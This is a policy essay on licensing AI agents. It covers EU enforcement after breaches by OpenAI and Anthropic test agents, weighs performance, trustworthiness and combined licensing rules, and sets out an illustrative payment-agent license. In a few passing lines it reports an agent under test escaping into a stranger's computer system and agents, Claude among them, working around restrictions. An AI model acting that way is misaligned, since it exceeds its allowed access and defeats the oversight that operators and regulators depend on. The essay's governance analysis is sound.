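The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, after the first breaches had become public. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office sent the requests after it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests concerned matters such as security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

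*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organizations in the EU. More than two months after the July announcements, a regulator with power over both companies apparently still lacked this basic fact about who had been harmed. The companies had published long technical accounts, but had not written them to answer a European regulator's questions.

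Stanciuc reported on December 6 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission's only official steps had been to request information and assess the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission was concerned the incidents might reflect a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Nobody has reported that the Commission suspects either company of lying.

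The case may fail on jurisdiction, because the AI Act exempts research done before a product reaches the market, and the breaches took place during testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in a laboratory, but it is much harder to justify once an agent under test has entered a stranger's computer system. The Act doesn't extend the exemption to testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission, and perhaps a court, would have to decide whether an accidental escape counts as such testing.

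If the exemption applies, Europe's power to withdraw a model from the market could do little about the dangers that became visible in 2026. Anthropic's breaches involved models running without the safeguards it adds to its released products, and one of those models was a research prototype that it didn't plan to release generally. A license to deploy would have the same limitation unless it also covered testing and internal use. California's DMV avoids this problem with robotaxis by requiring permits for both testing and deployment.

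### How much other agent developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic may be more open than most companies that sell agents. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents using public documents and correspondence with their developers. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card, a document describing a system's capabilities and risks.

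These counts measure what companies publish, not what they know or would tell a regulator. Some developers build on a model whose maker has published its own tests, but those tests may not cover what happens when the model gets new tools, accounts and permissions. The index also can't show whether the published results are accurate, which METR assessed for Anthropic's risk report.

The imbalance makes it risky to compare developers by their known incidents. Anthropic's record for 2026 looks long largely because the company searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. A developer that did not search its transcripts would look safer, as would a robotaxi company that did not report its crashes.

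## Should an operator's trustworthiness decide whether its AI agents may be deployed?

A government that wanted to license AI agents could choose among three rules:

- Under a performance rule, it would license any agent that works safely enough, whoever runs it.
- Under a trustworthiness rule, it would license any operator whose conduct justifies relying on its statements, and let that operator decide which of its agents are safe.
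- Under a combined rule, an operator would have to satisfy both conditions. A good safety record could not make up for misleading the regulator, and honesty could not make up for a dangerous agent.

California's robotaxi regulations are closest to the combined rule, because the DMV can suspend a permit for either dangerous driving or misrepresentation. Few published proposals for AI fit one rule exactly, but most resemble one more than the others.

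### The case for each rule

The performance rule has the simplest justification. An agent that empties someone's bank account does the same damage whether or not its operator is honest. A regulator can publish a pass mark and apply it equally to startups and large companies. A company that fails can also dispute a test result more easily than an official's opinion of its character.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) discusses a license that developers would need before widely deploying a new frontier model. It says licensing is justified only for the highest-risk activities and might overburden developers if governments applied it to the systems of the time. It also says a deployment license probably would not be enough, because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate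 that his company supported risk assessments before deployment as part of licensing.

A newer proposal, *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), would score a system separately for each use, on risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability. This makes sense because the same model is far more dangerous with access to a bank account than without it. But once an agent is deployed, most of the evidence about its performance comes from the operator, and an operator that reports only half its failures will look twice as safe as it is.

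The trustworthiness rule is based on the fact that the system keeps changing while the company stays the same. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. They suggest, for example, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general AI systems. They point out that a drug already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A widely used AI system resembles the bank's product because its safety depends on continuous monitoring and on how the company responds to new attacks.

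Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument supports judging the operator. A regulator that approves an agent in March has to rely on the company for whatever the agent has become by June. But they don't say that honesty should decide who gets a license, and they leave the requirements open.

Two other proposals come closer to a test of the company's conduct. A framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, which *Certified Safe* describes, would have granted licenses only to developers that maintained programs for managing risk, testing, governing data and reporting incidents. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes requiring developers to register their most advanced models by telling the government how they trained and tested them and what risks they know about. The models would not have to pass any test, but developers would face penalties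 for incomplete or fraudulent disclosures. Candor would therefore be the main condition of entering the market, although Hadfield intends the registry as a basis for later rules.

The combined rule requires both conditions because neither is good evidence for the other. An operator whose agent passes a test may still fail to report the next failure, and an operator with a candid history may still produce an agent that doesn't work. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for organizations deciding whether to use an agent, applies similar logic to technical evidence, legal permission and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk: "None of these conditions establishes the others."

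A second condition also means that the regulator will wrongly reject more good applicants. If it mistakenly rejects 5 percent of them on performance and, independently, 5 percent on trustworthiness, it will turn away almost 10 percent in total. That error rate is acceptable for agents that can move money or enter other people's computer systems, but not for agents that sort photographs. The combined rule is the most defensible of the three for high-stakes agents, provided that the regulator judges trustworthiness only by how the operator reports.

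### Knowing whose agent it is

All three rules depend on knowing which company to hold responsible. A robotaxi has a license plate, but a person who receives a message or a payment from an agent may not know who runs it.

Hadfield therefore proposes registering agents as well as models, much as states register corporations, so that a person with a legal claim can find out whom to sue. Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it. A regulator could then stop a dangerous agent by revoking its registration, because law-abiding businesses would no longer accept its orders. This would be a practical way to enforce a license, though it would do little about agents that deal mainly with criminals or break into systems.

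*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for several tiers of registration, backed by liability protection, a bond and a procedure for settling disputes. The paper also discusses a "permission envelope", a record of how much an agent may spend, what it may buy or borrow, whether it may delegate, and when its authority expires. It notes that the European Union's registry covers only certain high-risk systems, so it probably excludes most agents, and that the registry doesn't link what a system does to what its provider registered.

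Governments have begun to try out parts of this:

- In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner backed a draft bill to create a federal registry of trusted agents and make agents act in their users' interests, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*.
- Delaware proposed a new type of corporate entity for autonomous agents in July (PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) has the details).
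- Singapore's cybersecurity agency tells organizations to keep a registry of trusted agents and to verify each agent's identity, as *AI Identity* (2026) notes.
- Estonia plans a shared register linking an agent's code to a person. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the government has narrowed the plan to one agent per individual, with no companies at first.

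The Estonian experts warned that the register could create security risks and still miss its goals. A register that excludes companies would also be of little use for licensing, because companies run the agents that can do the most damage.

Britain already has something close to a license for financial AI agents. In November 2026, its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *Our approach to Agentic AI*. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that companies may need FCA authorization once their agents start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, and that calling themselves technology providers won't exempt them. The requirement comes from existing financial law and applies to the activity, whether a person or an agent carries it out. It may change, because the FCA plans to review the boundary of what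 it regulates within three to six months of its Mills Review of AI in retail finance (A&O Shearman, *Report issued by the Mills Review*).

### Where robotaxis are a good guide

AI agents share the features that made candor matter for robotaxis. The operator usually holds the logs, as both Cruise and Anthropic did.

Software updates to either kind of system can also introduce faults that earlier tests could not have caught. A routine update made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses. An agent can change even more abruptly if its operator switches the underlying model. For this reason, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that permission should depend on current evidence about the agent and its circumstances, rather than remain fixed after one approval.

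Rare failures can also go undetected in a large number of tests. If an agent completes 30,000 test payments without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, by the same reasoning that applies to miles without a crash. At that rate, an agent making 100,000 payments a day would make ten mistakes daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which nobody can guarantee because customers will ask for things the testers never imagined.

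### Where the comparison fails

The DMV could keep Waymo off freeways because the danger arose in a fixed place. An AI agent has no such territory, and one with a web browser can reach almost anything online. The nearest equivalent to a road restriction is the permission envelope, which restricts accounts, tools and amounts. It works only if software outside the agent enforces it, because agents sometimes work around restrictions, as Claude did.

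A robotaxi company is generally responsible for both the software and the service, but a business that offers an agent often rents the model from another company. The business sees the agent's failures first, while the developer knows more about their causes and may have seen the same fault elsewhere. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA holds financial firms and their senior managers responsible even when another company supplied the AI. That gives customers someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't ensure that the developer tells the firm about known faults, so a license should also require a contract that obliges the developer to disclose them to the firm.

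Licensing is harder still for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because suspending the developer won't stop the copies. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests a government registry of open-weight models that have passed safety tests. Businesses could deploy only registered models and would have to attest, under penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards. Even this performance test therefore depends on the deployer's honesty about later changes. Thomas acknowledges that such rules would work better on companies than on individuals. No license is likely to control a person who runs a model at home.

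Many of an AI agent's failures have no witnesses, unlike a robotaxi blocking a fire engine. Even the victims may not notice, as in two of the Anthropic breaches. A regulator will therefore have fewer outside records to compare with an operator's reports, and will find it harder to estimate how much the operator leaves out. This makes the argument for candor stronger for agents than for robotaxis, but it also makes candor harder to verify.

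Regulators also lack an agreed human standard for most of what agents do, whereas researchers can compare Waymo's crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads. Hadfield suggests a government could require autonomous vehicles to have fewer accidents than human drivers, but for chatbots that state falsehoods she suggests only "a designated level", which somebody would have to choose. Regulators could compare an agent that pays bills with a careful accountant or a forgetful customer, and the pass mark would be very different in each case. Until they agree on a standard, the performance rule will involve more judgment than its supporters suggest.

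### Objections to judging the operator

A regulator can look for incidents in records that the operator doesn't control, and check whether the operator reported them on time and corrected its mistakes. This doesn't require officials to measure the operator's character, which is hard to do and which they have no special talent for. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* warns against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on institutional faith without verifiable evidence, and the warning applies equally to an operator's safety claims. This check works less well for a new company, which has no record. Such a company could start with a small permission and build one.

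Favoritism is a more serious danger, and events in 2026 made it easy to imagine. According to Thomas, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended through informal negotiations. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August by the American AI policy group ARI, described the administration as regularly blocking model releases on unspecified criteria. An official with that much freedom could favor donors over political opponents when judging which operators are trustworthy.

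Two main proposals would remove that freedom. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, favors independent standards and audits over a regulator that the White House controls. Thomas proposes an industry-funded body under government supervision, modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Most of its board would be independent members whom the president could not remove. But moving power away from politicians can give it to the industry, and Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, argues from financial history that such bodies can't replace public oversight. A draft presidential order to create such a body had stalled by August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

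The best protection against favoritism, whoever holds the power, is to define untrustworthiness narrowly. The law could list specific acts, such as filing a false report or missing a deadline, and require written findings that a court can review. Favoritism is also possible under a rule based on performance, because officials choose the tests and the pass mark.

Large companies may gain from a trustworthiness condition because they have longer records and bigger compliance departments. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* reports that AI may make it easier for small firms to enter the market, while advantages in data, trust and access to suppliers may favor established ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan would spare small companies by regulating only the biggest spenders. That suits the risks of frontier development, but a small company with a badly built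 payment agent can still empty its customers' accounts. It would be better for regulators to judge an operator's reporting conduct instead of its reputation, and to scale the requirements to the scope of the permit. Large companies would still have some advantage, since independent log storage and audits cost proportionally more for a small operator.

Harsh penalties could also lead operators to hide failures or avoid looking for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue similarly that laws applying only to models with dangerous properties would discourage developers from investigating those properties. The problem is at least as serious for the performance rule, because a company can lose its permission by honestly reporting a failure.

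The regulator can reduce the problem by making concealment cost more than disclosure. Suppose that reporting a failure costs an operator *R*, that concealing it costs *C* if the regulator finds out, and that the chance of this is *p*. An operator that cares only about money will report if:

*C* > *R* / *p*

If a report leads to a three-week pause and the regulator discovers one concealed failure in eight, the penalty for concealment has to cost the operator more than a 24-week pause would. The regulator can also lower *R* by treating accidental failures leniently, as aviation regulators do, or raise *p* by getting better access to logs. Raising *p* is usually the best option, because very severe penalties are hard to impose and leniency can leave customers unprotected. The formula assumes that the operator already knows about the failure. A penalty set this way gives operators no reason to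 look for failures, so they also need a separate duty to monitor.

Operators can also appear open by publishing long safety reports and meeting officials often while leaving out what matters. According to ARI, each of the three leading AI developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over two years. In November 2026, Britain's four digital regulators wrote to ministers about personal AI agents, in a letter published by their joint forum (DRCF, 2026). *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) quotes their complaint that companies' "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators". Early meetings are useful, but a regulator that rewarded them with a license would mostly encourage more meetings. It should give credit only for disclosures it has checked, especially ones that made the operator look bad.

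The last objection is that an honest operator can still be dangerous. The Uber and Waymo cases showed this, so trustworthiness cannot be the only condition for deployment. Under the combined rule, the regulator would restrict a dangerous operator's agents even if the operator were honest.

### An illustrative license for a payment agent

A hypothetical license for an agent that pays customers' household bills shows how the combined rule might work. The design below is not a published proposal, and its numbers are only examples. Payments are a relatively easy case because banks keep their own records and customers can notice missing money.

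The FCA's questions for financial firms are a good starting point. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognize an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how customers can get help if something goes wrong. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA also wants agents to have clear limits.

| Part of the license | Illustrative rule |
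|---|---|
| Entry: performance | The agent completes 30,000 varied test payments, including attempted scams, without one that the customer did not authorize. The operator repeats the test after any major update or change of model. |
| Entry: trustworthiness | The operator discloses past incidents and regulatory findings, names a senior person who answers for its reports, and shows that it can detect faulty payments that the regulator plants in a trial. |
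| Limits | $200 per payment and $1,000 per customer per week, only to payees the customer has approved, with no borrowing. The bank enforces the limits. |
| Incident | Any payment that is unauthorized, duplicated or sent to the wrong payee, even if the operator refunds it, and any attempt to exceed the limits, even if the bank blocks it. |
| Reporting clock | First report within 24 hours of anyone working for the operator, including contractors, learning of the incident. Full account within ten days. Corrections within two days. |
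| Monitoring | The operator compares its payments with bank records every day. |
| Logs | An independent company stores a copy of every action as it happens. The operator can't edit or delete the copy. |

The incident definition includes refunded and blocked payments because they reveal a fault before it does serious harm. The reporting deadline runs from when a contractor learns of an incident, because Cruise's contractors had evidence of the dragging before its executives did. The daily comparison covers operators that are slow to discover incidents, which a reporting deadline can't do.

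Independent logs would help only if the regulator knew which records to check. If 1 in 10,000 payments is faulty, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of containing a faulty one. The regulator should therefore draw most of its sample from refunds, complaints and payments that banks blocked, and compare those with the operator's reports. The logs would also expose people's private spending to another company, so the regulator should be able to open only the records in its sample.

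The sanction would depend on the type of failure. For unsafe payments, the regulator would lower the limits, stop one kind of payment or suspend the agent. For poor reporting, it would start with a fine and closer outside checks, and it would suspend the operator for deliberate concealment. Thomas proposes a similar scale for frontier developers, from extra testing and stricter monitoring up to suspension for major violations. Any suspension would have to leave customers a way to pay their bills themselves.

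To return after a performance suspension, the operator would repair the fault, pass new tests that target it, and restart with lower limits. After a suspension for concealment, an outside reviewer would also check the operator's earlier incidents. The operator would correct its reports, identify who withheld the information, and accept a year of independent monitoring. The regulator would have to decide within 30 days of the application.

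Suppose an operator updates its agent, and the agent begins to treat payment reminders as new bills. Each day, 400 customers pay a bill of about $150 twice, overpaying by a total of about $60,000. The entry test had included no reminders.

**The operator reports the fault.** The operator finds the duplicate payments in its daily comparison on Tuesday morning. It stops bill payments, tells the regulator that day and refunds the customers. The regulator imposes no fine but keeps bill payments suspended for three weeks, until the agent passes a new test that includes reminders. If the same fault returned after the repair, the regulator would extend the suspension even if the operator reported it promptly.

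**A late report.** The operator has neglected its daily comparison. A contractor who handles complaints notices the duplicate payments on Tuesday, but nobody passes this on. The compliance department hears about them on Friday of the following week and reports them that day, nine days late. By then, 4,800 customers have overpaid a total of $720,000. The regulator stops bill payments until the agent passes the new test, fines the operator and requires an outside auditor to check its monitoring for six months. It also compares the operator's earlier reports with refund records. If they match, the failure looks like poor internal control, and a suspension for dishonesty would be excessive.

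The executive responsible for reports learns of the duplicates on Tuesday. The company repairs the agent and refunds all 400 customers the same day, but he tells the staff not to record an incident. Three months later, the regulator finds the refunds in its sample. Although the agent now passes every test and no customer has lost money, the regulator suspends the operator for at least six months and bars the executive from signing reports for any licensed operator.

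| | Performance rule | Trustworthiness rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest failure | Bill payments stop until the agent passes a new test | No action | Bill payments stop until the agent passes a new test |
| Late report | Bill payments stop until the agent passes a new test | Fine and outside checks | Both |
| Concealed failure, already repaired | No action | Suspension | Suspension |

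A six-month suspension is defensible, though it may seem harsh for hiding a fault that the company repaired within a day. Reporting the fault would have meant a three-week pause, so a much shorter suspension would make hiding the next one a reasonable risk. The regulator also has to doubt the operator's other reports until someone has checked them.

This design would still miss failures that leave no refund, complaint or blocked payment. An agent might always choose the more expensive of two electricity plans that its customer had approved, perhaps because the supplier's website had influenced it. The bank and the customer would see only an authorized payment for a bill that was due. The regulator would learn of the fault only if it happened to study how the agent chose between plans, or if the operator noticed the fault and chose to report it.
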